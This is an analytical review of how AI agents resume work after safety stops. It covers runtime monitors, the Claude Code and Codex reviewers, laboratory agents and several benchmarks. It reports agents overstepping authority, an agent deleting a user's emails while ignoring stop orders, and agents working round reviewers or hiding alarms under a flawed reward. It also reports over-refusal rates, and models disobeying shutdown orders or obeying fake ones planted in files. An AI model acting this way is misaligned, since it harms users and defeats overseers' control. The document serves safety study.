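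The person can also give permission in advance, for example through a written rule that restores normal batches after a successful full-speed test. Weber and Taneja's rule is stricter and requires a person to authorize each promotion. But the Simplex results suggest that advance permission is reasonable if a separate program can reliably stop the agent again before it does lasting damage. If no program can, the decision to restore the agent's powers is the only safeguard against that damage, and a person should make it each time.

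Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer is careless, and recommend occasionally planting errors to find out which. For habits, they would stop automatic tests from admitting new scripts if a reviewer approves requests within seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months. They have not shown that these measures work. The experiments in the two papers measured the quality, consistency and cost of the agents' work, not whether people restored powers at the right time.

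### What language-model agents lack

An agent built on a language model often has no equivalent of a rover's brake, the equations that describe its movement or the sensor that measures its distance to an obstacle. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call it an open question how to adapt safety methods like Simplex to such agents.

Software agents often have no verified backup. A vehicle can brake safely for almost any obstacle, but no single action is safe for a software agent in every situation. Stopping a database copy may leave customers unable to place orders, and reversing it may erase changes they have made since. Some specialized agents do have a backup. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, a rules engine chooses between the output of AI agents and that of validated tools, such as equation solvers and algorithms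 that keep aircraft apart.

Another approach is to check backup plans while the system runs instead of verifying a backup controller beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) requires an approved plan for staying safe before the system starts. At each step, the decision module accepts a new action only if it comes with a new plan that passes the same check. If the check fails or takes too long, the system follows the last approved plan. The paper proves that this is safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided the check is correct.

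For the database copy, a separate program could block each batch until it has tested the commands for undoing that batch on a copy of the data. The undo plan would have to work even if the connection fails during the batch, so it could not depend on the same faulty switch.

Checking a plan also requires a model of its consequences, and for most software that model is incomplete. A copy of the database can show how a command would change the tables, but not how a billing program will respond to those changes or what a customer will do after receiving the wrong invoice. The return rule in the Neural Simplex Architecture also requires predicting what the controller will do over the next $T$ steps. A language model may choose different actions each time, so the next run may differ from a successful rehearsal.

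*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that engineers should verify the parts around a large model, such as the rules for what its outputs may do, rather than try to prove the whole model correct. Two recent systems similarly separate proposals from decisions, but neither claims the guarantees of Simplex. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect, but its judgment of whether a change is sensible is probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models' advice for industrial plants, using an independent evaluator to decide whether each proposed action is acceptable, but it is a benchmark and doesn't protect a running plant.

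The recoverable region is also hard to measure. The rover's sensors show that it is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, but no instrument shows how close a database agent is to doing something irreversible. Sometimes the available readings can't even distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for this case:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of permitting work when the hazard is present, and $\beta$ is the chance of blocking work when it is safe. $\delta$ measures how much the readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike.

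In the earlier example, a sound checksum program reads clear in 95% of safe cases and 10% of hazardous ones, so $\delta$ is 0.85. A rule that blocks only 5% of safe restarts must then permit at least 10% of dangerous ones. If the idle switch hides the fault, the program reads clear in 80% of hazardous cases, $\delta$ falls to 0.15, and the same rule must permit at least 80% of dangerous restarts. Even a more capable agent would need a better test to permit fewer dangerous restarts without blocking more safe ones.

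The company can still define a rough recoverable region with yes-or-no conditions. The old database must be complete, with a record of every change since the copy began. No other program may have used the new rows. Someone must have tested the undo commands, and those commands must be able to finish before customers need the service again. While these conditions hold, the agent can copy small batches because a mistake can be repaired. Erasing the old database would break the first condition, so an agent with reduced powers should not be able to do it, even if every checksum matches.

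## How do current AI agents resume?

Coding agents usually keep working after a monitor blocks one of their actions, and stop to wait for a person only after several blocks. Agents that run laboratory instruments are more likely to wait for a person. Few of these systems check whether the hazard is gone, and some record the stop only in the agent's conversation, where it can get lost.

### Claude Code and Codex

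In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews actions before they run. When it blocks one, Claude receives the reason and can try something else, while the user is notified and may approve a retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, automatic approval pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. According to Anthropic's documentation, automatic approval resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about.

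This fallback reduces the agent's autonomy only until the user approves one command. That approval also restores automatic approval for all later commands, even if nobody has found out why the classifier kept flagging commands. The prompt therefore combines the reset and the restart, which factory rules keep separate. It also relies on the same kind of approval that 1,053 testers gave to most of the dangerous commands they saw.

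According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. That is plausible, because three blocks in a row rarely happen by chance. If the classifier independently blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would block all three of any given three one time in a million. A run of blocks therefore probably has a common cause. It could be that the classifier has no record that a server belongs to the company, or that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't. The user has to find out which, because the number of blocks is the same either way.

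Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its rules as of May 2026:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| At the limit | The user has to approve actions | The agent's turn ends |
| What an approval does | Runs the action and restores automatic approval | Allows one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may deny again |

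If the reviewer blocked one in every ten actions, an agent would reach Claude Code's limit after 200 actions but would never reach Codex's. If the reviewer repeatedly blocked two actions and allowed the next, Codex would stop the agent at the 14th action and Claude Code at the 29th.

When the reviewer in Codex denies an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the reviewer examined 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

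The database agent might proceed more safely by copying batch 41 into a test table, whereas writing to the new database through a different account would be a workaround. OpenAI instructs Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Trębacz and colleagues explain that stopping the agent after repeated denials makes it less likely to game the reviewer.

Claude Code has no such stop when it runs unattended in automatic mode. At the limit, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This lets it finish parts of an overnight job unrelated to the block, but it also gives a misguided agent more attempts.

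Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. If an agent tried ten different dangerous commands and the classifier's errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 69%. Stopping the agent after three blocks in a row would lower that chance to 30%. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier tends to treat similar commands alike.

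A company has to opt in to this arrangement, however. By default, recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in manual mode, which denies any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged for that approval in advance.

### When a user sets a condition

Claude Code has a stricter rule for limits that the user states in conversation. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit in a later message. Claude's own judgment that a condition has been met doesn't lift it.

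Suppose an employee tells the database agent, "Don't copy while the checks are failing." In ordinary English, this means the agent may continue once the checks pass, but under Anthropic's rule it must wait to hear from her. The agent will sometimes wait needlessly, but the rule prevents it from deciding for itself that the problem is resolved because eleven minutes have passed without a failed check.

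Her reply also has to be specific, because a user can clear a block only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. Claude Code blocks production migrations by default, so "carry on" might not clear batch 41. Because an approval normally covers one action, the other 59 batches would need either 59 more messages or a standing approval.

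The classifier may have less information about the hazard than the employee does. Claude Code removes the results of the agent's commands from the requests it sends to the classifier, so that malicious text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. The classifier would receive the command to copy batch 41 but not the mismatches at batch 40, unless the company had configured its software to add a note about them. It can detect a risky command, but it has little basis for determining whether an earlier fault has gone away.

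### Three laboratory agents

*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures electronic devices at very low temperatures. If the agent identifies any concern about the safety of the device or the equipment, it stops, notifies the operator and leaves autonomous mode. It resumes autonomous work only when the operator grants autonomy again.

The operator authorizes autonomous mode with an agreed phrase. The agent then reads the state of the equipment without changing it and checks, for example, that the magnet is at zero field and that the safety limits are correct. Autonomous mode starts only if every check passes.

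HERA stopped while testing a device made of three layers of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. An electrode called a gate controls how many electrons the device holds, and very little current should leak through the gate's insulation. During the first leakage check, the current rose more steeply than the voltage, which can be an early sign of failing insulation. The voltages were still within the device's safety limits, so an alarm based only on those limits would not have gone off.

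HERA waited 11.4 hours for the operator to rule that the leakage was acceptable. That is nearly as long as a whole measurement session; two sessions on another device took 13 and 14 hours of active work. A failed gate could have ruined the sample, while waiting used only equipment time, though the wait looks needless in hindsight. HERA later reached the same conclusion about the device as an expert whose answer had been sealed beforehand.

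PACE-SIMS may try again once before it calls for help. Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-SIMS*, built it to run an instrument that fires ions at a thin film and identifies the particles they knock loose. Each measurement destroys the spot it samples. At each checkpoint, the agent has four options:

- Accept the result and continue.
- Correct a setting and measure again at a spare location.
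- Repeat the measurement once with the same settings, if the failure looks temporary.
- Hold until a person responds.

The ion source cut out partway through one measurement of an 8.1-hour run. The agent repeated the measurement at a spare location, and the signal was about 30% too weak. It concluded that the fault was persistent, so it stayed paused. An operator realigned the source, the next attempt passed, and the run continued without human help for its final 6.7 hours.

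Using one spare location for the repeat was justified, because the first failure alone could have been a momentary dropout. There was also stronger evidence for restarting than a cleared alarm usually provides, because someone had corrected the cause and the next measurement tested the repair.

Work resumed 13 minutes after the weak measurement finished, whereas HERA waited more than 50 times as long. The fault came within the first hour and a half, when the operator was probably still nearby after watching the first few measurements. So the delay can vary widely between two systems that both wait for a person, depending on when the fault occurs.

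*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that decides which of 28 reaction mixtures an instrument should analyze next. If someone else is using the instrument or its queue is full, the software rejects the agent's request, and the agent can submit it again later. A latched emergency stop ends autonomous operation and blocks new requests until a person deliberately releases it.

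The emergency stop also freezes the automatic messages that wake the agent when a result arrives. The stop doesn't interrupt a measurement that is already running, so without the freeze, the result would wake the agent, which might start planning the next measurement.

Liu and colleagues' agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. But nobody used the emergency stop during physical operation, and the team hasn't tested a campaign in which a dangerous condition pauses the agent and a person then decides whether it resumes.

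The campaign's approval process could be bypassed. The researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 measurements to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record. Anyone who can edit a stop's record in this way can release the stop without using the reset.

### The case for automatic recovery

AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, favours automatic recovery, arguing that relying only on people scales poorly and can turn routine faults into incidents. HERA lost 11.4 hours to a single question, and a company with 200 agents could have many such questions every night.

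AWS recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service an agent uses. In its example settings, the breaker opens if half of the requests in 60 seconds fail or if five in a row time out, then tests the service every 30 seconds. Meanwhile, the agent can use an alternative tool, continue at reduced quality and tell its users, or call for a person as a last resort. AWS also recommends deliberately causing failures every three months, outside live systems, to check that recovery works.

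This approach suits a service that has stopped responding, because the failure is obvious and a test request does little harm. It is less useful at batch 40, since storing a garbled address may not cause an error.

Frequent testing can also produce a false success, so an agent that retests repeatedly should need more than one success before it resumes. Suppose the fault persists, and each test independently has a 10% chance of missing it. An agent that resumes after the first successful test has an 88% chance of resuming within 20 tests, or ten minutes at one test every 30 seconds. If it needs three successes in a row, the chance falls to about 1.6%.

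*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that an agent should never rely on permission it received earlier. Before each action, software checks the current evidence. It allows the action if the evidence shows that the action is permitted and denies it if the evidence shows that it isn't. If the evidence is incomplete, the agent halts, then looks for what is missing or narrows the action, and tries again.

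More formally, let $D(a)$ be the set of facts that permission for action $a$ depends on. The software can reach a decision only if the facts are consistent, none of them depends on something still unresolved, and

$$U(d) \le \theta \quad \text{for every } d \in D(a)$$

where $U(d)$ is the uncertainty about fact $d$ and $\theta$ is a limit. In Fernandez's example, a payment depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator, and $\theta$ is 0.2. If the account is active, the payment is within its limit and the uncertainty about the risk is 0.1, the payment goes ahead. If that uncertainty is 0.35, the agent halts. A payment above the transaction limit gets a denial.

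Separating "no" from "unknown" is useful at batch 40. While the checks fail, the agent has a reason not to copy. Once the checks pass for no apparent reason, it may not know enough, and it should look for more evidence before resuming or giving up.

But the result depends on which facts someone puts in $D(a)$. If it contains only the latest checksum, the agent resumes at minute eleven. If it also contains the cause of the mismatches, the agent stays halted until it has evidence of the cause. Fernandez acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that the list is complete or the rules are correct.

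The limit on uncertainty, $\theta$, matters just as much. Fernandez criticizes systems that act whenever the risk seems acceptable, but an agent that uses $\theta$ can behave the same way. If the company measured uncertainty as the chance that a hazard remains, both earlier results, 1.6% and 11.6%, would be below the limit of 0.2, and the agent would resume even if stopping had hidden the symptom.

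Fernandez also argues that a halted agent will eventually resume if the missing facts become observable, the software finishes its calculation, and the evidence stays stable until then. But the formal theorem guarantees only that the agent will reach a decision, which could be a denial.

An intermittent fault may violate the third assumption, and Fernandez warns that an agent in a volatile environment could switch rapidly between halting and working. The first can also fail, because nobody may ever discover why a fault disappeared. The agent would then wait forever unless someone decided to accept the risk.

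Finally, if the security team stopped the database copy, $D(a)$ must include the fact that the team has released the stop, and only the team should be able to change that fact. Fernandez leaves testing in real systems to future work, so the proposal is best understood as a way to organize the decision.

### What to check before resuming

An agent with permission and a working connection can still do harm by repeating an action it has already taken. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that issues a refund, but the confirmation gets lost. Before a replacement program takes over, the person who requested the refund loses the authority to issue one. The customer may receive the money twice if the program sends the request again, but its records may be wrong if it assumes the refund failed.

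They recommend that a system determine, when it resumes, whether it now has permission to send a new request, whether an earlier request could still take effect, and whether it has lasting evidence of what happened.

Here is how the database agent could write batch 40 twice by neglecting the second question:

| Minute | What happens | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends batch 40, but the rows get stuck in a network queue | The checks fail, and it halts |
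| 10 | The agent looks for batch 40 in the new database | No rows |
| 10½ | The agent sends batch 40 again, and this copy arrives | The checks pass, and it moves on to batch 41 |
| 11 | The first copy arrives | Nothing, because it has finished checking batch 40 |

The new database may now hold two records for each of 10,000 customers. If the agent had left batch 40 alone, the first copy would have arrived at minute eleven and the checks would have passed, as they did in the original example.

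Looking for the rows was sensible, but Marla and Bhatnagar point out that an empty search can't prove a request failed while the request might still go through. Before sending batch 40 again, the agent needs to make sure the first copy can't arrive, perhaps by closing the old connection and having the database confirm that it has discarded any unfinished writes.

A unique label for each batch would also help if the database kept the labels long enough to refuse a second batch with the same one.

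Marla and Bhatnagar compared four ways of handling an interruption. They ran 42 simulated cases for each method, which varied when the interruption happened, whether permission changed and what the outside service could report. The results were the same on two platforms for running agents, LangGraph and Temporal:

| Method | Handled correctly | Job completed correctly | Action repeated | Left unresolved |
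|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again using the old permission | 30 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Check permission, then send again | 36 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Send again with the original label | 31 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Look up the first request and never resend | 42 | 21 | 0 | 6 |

Each method also correctly refused 15 jobs that were no longer permitted. Checking permission before resending a request halved the number of repeated actions but didn't increase the number of completed jobs. The check can't catch every duplicate, because a duplicate request may still be permitted. Labels prevented some duplicates but couldn't be used to check whether the program still had permission.

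Looking up the first request worked best, but it left six cases unresolved. A company using this method would need someone to follow up on such cases, or the jobs could stay unfinished indefinitely.

The simulations used scripted decisions rather than a language model, and the same project produced both the methods and the program that scored them. The simulations show that these mistakes are distinct and can happen on real platforms, but not how often agents make them.

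In the simulations, a program could keep permission to look up an old request after losing permission to send a new one. The company should separate these permissions too. If a stop blocks all access to the new database, the agent can't find out what happened to batch 40, and neither can anyone who relies on its report.

The agent must also check whether anything has changed since it stopped. Suppose a customer corrected her address in the old database at minute five. The second copy of batch 40, sent at minute ten and a half, contains the correction, but the first copy doesn't. If the new database replaces existing records instead of adding duplicates, the first copy will restore the old address when it arrives late. The row count would still be correct, so the agent has to compare the rows' contents with the old database again before it continues.

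### How an agent can lose a stop

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. During a long job, the agent's software may make room by replacing earlier messages with a summary, a process called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out an order to stop or wait, the agent may keep working.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. In February 2026, she asked it to review her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, during which the agent appears to have lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails.

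Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. The programmer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which she asks it at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, tells it "Do not do that" a minute later, and by 6:03 has ordered it twice more to stop. The agent kept going. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that she had to intervene physically.

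Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and she wasn't certain of every detail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find, but may have missed something. Losing the first instruction would explain why the agent began deleting emails but not why it ignored three new messages, so the system probably had a second fault in how it handled interruptions.

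The weeks of success on the test inbox were also misleading, because that inbox was too small to fill the agent's memory and trigger the problem.

Anthropic warns of a similar risk in Claude Code. The classifier rereads a user's stated limits from the conversation each time it checks an action, and the software doesn't store them as rules. If compaction removes the message that states a limit, both the agent and the classifier can lose that limit, and the classifier then can't block an action for breaking it.

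A hazard pause could make this more likely. Suppose an employee tells the database agent not to write anything until she has inspected the switch. While it waits, the agent reads thousands of log entries and compares rows, which fills its memory. The software then summarizes the conversation as "Batch 40 now passes. Next: batch 41." This leaves out her instruction, which was the only reason not to continue. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving the instruction, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries.

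For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a *deny rule*, a setting that blocks specified actions in every mode. Compaction can't remove the rule because it isn't part of the conversation. But the rule may match only the command as written, so a script that does the same thing under another name could get past it. For the database copy, it would be safer for the separate program that holds the database password to enforce the employee's stop, because that program would block every write even if the stop was no longer in the agent's context.

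## How can an agent be trained and tested to resume correctly?

Developers can train an agent to resume correctly by penalizing it both for resuming too early and for waiting longer than necessary. They can test it on episodes that look the same when the alarm clears but call for different decisions. Researchers have trained agents to ask for help and tested whether agents stop when told to, but they know much less about what agents do after an alarm clears.

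### How a reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behavior more common, so an agent has little reason to learn anything the reward leaves out. Suppose developers use it to train the database agent on simulated migrations. If they reward only finished copies, waiting never increases the reward, so the agent learns to resume at once. If they penalize only harm, the agent can get a perfect score by pausing forever. If they penalize harm only when it follows an alarm the agent reported, the agent can get a perfect score by never reporting one.

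A reward that covers both errors, delay and honest reporting could look like this:

$$R = 10F - HP - 10N - t - KC$$

$F$ is 1 if the agent finishes the copy, even if the data is garbled. $P$ is 1 if it resumes while the fault is still present. $N$ is 1 if it is still paused in the morning although continuing would have been safe, and $C$ is 1 if it hides an alarm. Otherwise, each is 0. $t$ is the delay in hours, and $H$ and $K$ set the penalties for resuming too early and for hiding an alarm.

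Take the earlier case in which stopping hid the symptom, so the chance that the fault remains is 11.6%. The agent can resume at once or stay paused for eight hours until morning. It can also spend half an hour on a full-speed test, which misses 10% of faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound connections, and resume only if the test passes. These are the average rewards if it reports honestly:

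| Penalty $H$ | Resume at once | Test first | Stay paused | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 | 6.2 | −16.8 | To resume without testing |
| 200 | −13.1 | 4.2 | −16.8 | To test first |
| 5,000 | −567.8 | −51.3 | −16.8 | To stay paused |

Testing first is the best choice for any penalty between about 35 and 2,000. With a penalty of 20, half an hour of testing isn't worthwhile. With a penalty of 5,000, the agent stays paused even after a successful test, because a 1.4% chance of a fault is still too high. The developers don't need an exact figure, but they could easily set a penalty outside this range if they never calculated the range.

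The reward needs a separate term for honest reporting. Suppose $H$ is 200, but the developers discover only one in ten premature resumptions when the agent hasn't reported an alarm. Hiding the alarm and resuming at once then earns 7.7 on average, compared with 4.2 for reporting it and testing. If the developers check the agent's report against the checksum program's log in one run out of ten, and the penalty $K$ for hiding an alarm is 50, hiding it earns only 2.7. A bonus for each reported alarm would be a mistake, because the agent could earn it by inventing alarms.

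In a simulation, developers can score every run rather than just one in ten. They planted the fault themselves, so they can check the state of the simulated databases instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Training agents to ask, defer or look again

*PACT* (2026), a project on robots that assist people, trains a model to decide when to ask a person a question. Its training loss, a score that the model learns to make as small as possible, has a cost for each of two errors:

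$$\mathcal{L} = c_{\text{err}}\, e\, P(\text{don't ask}) + c_{\text{ask}}\, P(\text{ask})$$

Here $e$ is 1 if not asking would lead to a wrong decision, $c_{\text{err}}$ is the cost of that error, and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of interrupting someone. The model asks when its estimated probability that it should ask is above $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{err}}$. If a wait costs $200 and a corrupted copy costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.4%. A database agent that used its estimate of the hazard as this probability would therefore ask at both 1.6% and 11.6%. But the loss assumes that asking prevents the error. If the reviewer were as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester, asking at 1.6% would cost more than it saved.

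Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, trained a model to ask better questions. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, most of which an agent would miss until it had started work. Their score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that were relevant) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolved):

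$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, only 8% of which are relevant, scores 14.5%. Without a penalty for irrelevant questions, it could score well by asking about everything.

Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. After reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1, a smaller model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. But every task in the benchmark has something to ask about, and the simulated person always answers at once, so an agent trained this way doesn't learn what to do when the only person who could answer is unavailable.

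An agent can also hand its task to a stronger model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model repeatedly estimates its chance of success and hands over the task when doing so has a higher expected value than continuing. The method has been tested mainly in simulation, and it works only if the estimates match how often the model succeeds.

A paused agent's information also goes out of date. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) trains a policy that decides when an agent should observe its surroundings again. Over 300 test runs, the policy turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. The gain was largest, from 60% to 69.3%, when the agent's information was two steps out of date. The policy wasn't clearly better than observing again whenever something looked unusual.

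The robot system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to resumption. It pauses after an anomaly, makes a corrective movement and checks whether the required physical condition has returned. The project trains a model on the corrections, but fixed limits of three physical retries and 60 seconds determine when recovery ends. Phan and colleagues similarly retrained a rover's network while its backup was in control, but a fixed rule returned control to the network.

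None of these methods trains an agent to decide whether to resume after an alarm clears. The agent could be trained on simulated migrations with the reward above, but this proposal has no results yet.

### Episodes that look the same at minute eleven

A test of resumption needs cases in which the agent can't guess the right answer from how the situation is described. Zhao and Lin (2026) build such cases in *DEPUTYBENCH* by giving an office agent the same request in two simulated companies. A record that the agent must look up makes the request legitimate in only one of them. The agent passes the pair only if it does the work in that company and causes no harm in the other. An agent that always complies or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the pairs.

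The company could build eight versions of batch 40 in the same way, by varying whether the fault is gone, whether the stop is latched and whether a person is available. In all eight, the same checks pass at minute eleven. To tell the versions apart, the agent can test the connection at full speed, read the record of the stop and call the employee on duty. Each version must include some way to find out whether the fault remains, because otherwise even a perfect agent could only guess.

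| Stop | Person | If the fault is gone | If the fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not latched | Available | Test, then resume | Test, stay paused and report the fault |
| Not latched | Away | Test, then resume | Test, stay paused and limit the harm from waiting |
| Latched | Available | Present the evidence and resume only after a release | Report the fault and stay stopped |
| Latched | Away | Stay stopped and leave a report | Stay stopped and leave a report |

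Four measures describe how well an agent does:

- The *premature-resumption rate* is the share of runs with the fault still present in which the agent resumes.
- The *needless-wait rate* is the share of runs in which the agent is still paused at the time limit, although the fault is gone and the agent was free to resume.
- The *time to resume* runs from the end of the fault to the agent's next write. Runs in which the agent never resumes should count as longer than the time limit, since leaving them out would flatter an agent that resumes only in easy cases.
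- *Behaviour after a second alarm* is how the other three measures change when the alarm returns after a restart.

Testers should separately count runs in which an agent lifts a latched stop after the fault has gone. Continuing is safe in these runs, so the agent makes neither of the two errors, but it still overrides someone's decision.

The second alarm matters because it can mean something different from the first. In the earlier example, if stopping hides the symptom, the monitor reads clear in 72 faulty cases and 551 safe ones. If the agent resumes copying in all of them, the monitor detects 90% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the safe cases, or about 65 true alarms and 28 false ones. A second alarm then signals a real fault 70% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the first. If the clear reading had been reliable, the figure would be 23%, so an agent that responds to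 every alarm in the same way will get one of these cases wrong.

DeputyBench results suggest that both kinds of error would appear. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, passed almost the same share of pairs (59.8% and 59.3%), so that score alone would not show how differently they failed. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon completed 91.7% of them, but in 34.3% of the other cases it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to.

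In 78.3% of the violations across all 11 models, the agent opened a record too early. In only 9.3%, it already had enough evidence but made the wrong decision. In a separate set of tasks, Zhao and Lin gave four models a list of conditions to check, without revealing the results. The models' success rates on tasks with protected records rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. Before any training, the company could try giving the database agent a similar list of what to check before a restart.

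Telling a temporary fault from a lasting one is a separate skill. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made tools fail either once or permanently, so that the right response was to retry, use another tool or stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed, 49% when a tool returned an error once, and only 6% when a tool returned a plausible but wrong result once. A prompt warning that tools might fail raised completion to 76% with the single error and 28% with the single wrong result. A garbled address that the new database accepts resembles the wrong result, the harder of the two failures. The benchmark's temporary faults affect only the first call, so it doesn't test how an agent handles a loose connector that works for an hour and fails again.

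### Resuming without clearance

One existing benchmark counts resuming without clearance as a failure. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,072 simulated scenarios in which an AI attacker pressures an agent to do something unsafe, usually over four turns or fewer. Across 12 agents, the average unsafe rate was 47.1%. AI judges decided what was unsafe, and human reviewers agreed with the main judge 78% of the time.

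In the interruption scenarios, a person or a monitoring system stops a job, such as moving goods in a warehouse or dispensing medicine. The attacker then urges the agent to carry on, perhaps by arguing that the job is nearly finished. According to one of the four judges, agents failed in 12.3% of these runs, the lowest rate in any of the 16 categories. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed in 91% of its runs. The other eleven models averaged about 5%, and three of them never failed.

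The same judge found failures in 84.7% of runs in which the agent received a correction. The agent adjusted too slowly or too little, or accepted the correction without changing what it did. A paused agent could fail in the same way even after obeying the stop. For example, if an employee releases the database agent and tells it to use a different connection, the agent might still resume its old plan.

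A separate analysis of 2,688 runs measured what Jia and colleagues call over-refusal, in which an agent refuses or stops even though it could safely make progress. The overall rate was 8.7%. It ranged from 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the least safe model, to 25.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was among the safest. The rate doesn't measure how often agents wait needlessly, because an agent that drafts a summary or asks for confirmation isn't counted, even if it then waits all night for no reason. In the interruption scenarios, the attacker isn't allowed to invent permission to resume, and an agent that never resumes counts as safe.

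Agents also continue old work after their permissions change, and permissions can easily change during a long pause. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures that followed such a change. In the most common kind, 29.9% of the total, the agent carried on with earlier jobs or transactions or kept using remembered information. In another 19.4%, the agent kept using a permission it had lost.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed the authority a user gives them. They developed 44 real cases into 286 tasks and left the unauthorized actions technically possible, because an agent that can delete a file may not have permission to. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

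Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and setup. More reasoning barely changed the rate. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, so a reward for finishing would have reinforced those actions too. Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as an overdue migration, than when given malicious instructions (23.5% of runs compared with 17.6%).

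Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because an agent may be more likely to ask when a limit is easy to notice, and it would probably respect such a limit anyway.

The 19.2% covers many kinds of overstepping, such as posting in a forum from the user's account, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents restart without permission. The true rate of overstepping in these tasks could be higher, because Zhang and colleagues counted only actions they had listed in advance. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, whereas an agent paused overnight has far more time to make a mistake.

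### Do agents stop when told to?

In a shutdown test, researchers order an agent to stop partway through a task and record whether it does. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such an order into recordings of agents at work. It tested seven models 63,000 times, with six different orders, on two sets of programming tasks and on real developers' sessions. It also gave the models a way to confirm that the order was genuine by checking a digital signature.

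The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. An earlier experiment had no signature check. It also included fake orders hidden in files or search results that the agent read, where the right response was to keep working. These are the results for the set of tasks with the most failures:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without | Obeyed a fake order |
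|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that obeyed nearly every genuine order often obeyed fake ones too. A paused agent has the same problem in reverse, because a message saying "you may continue" can also be fake.

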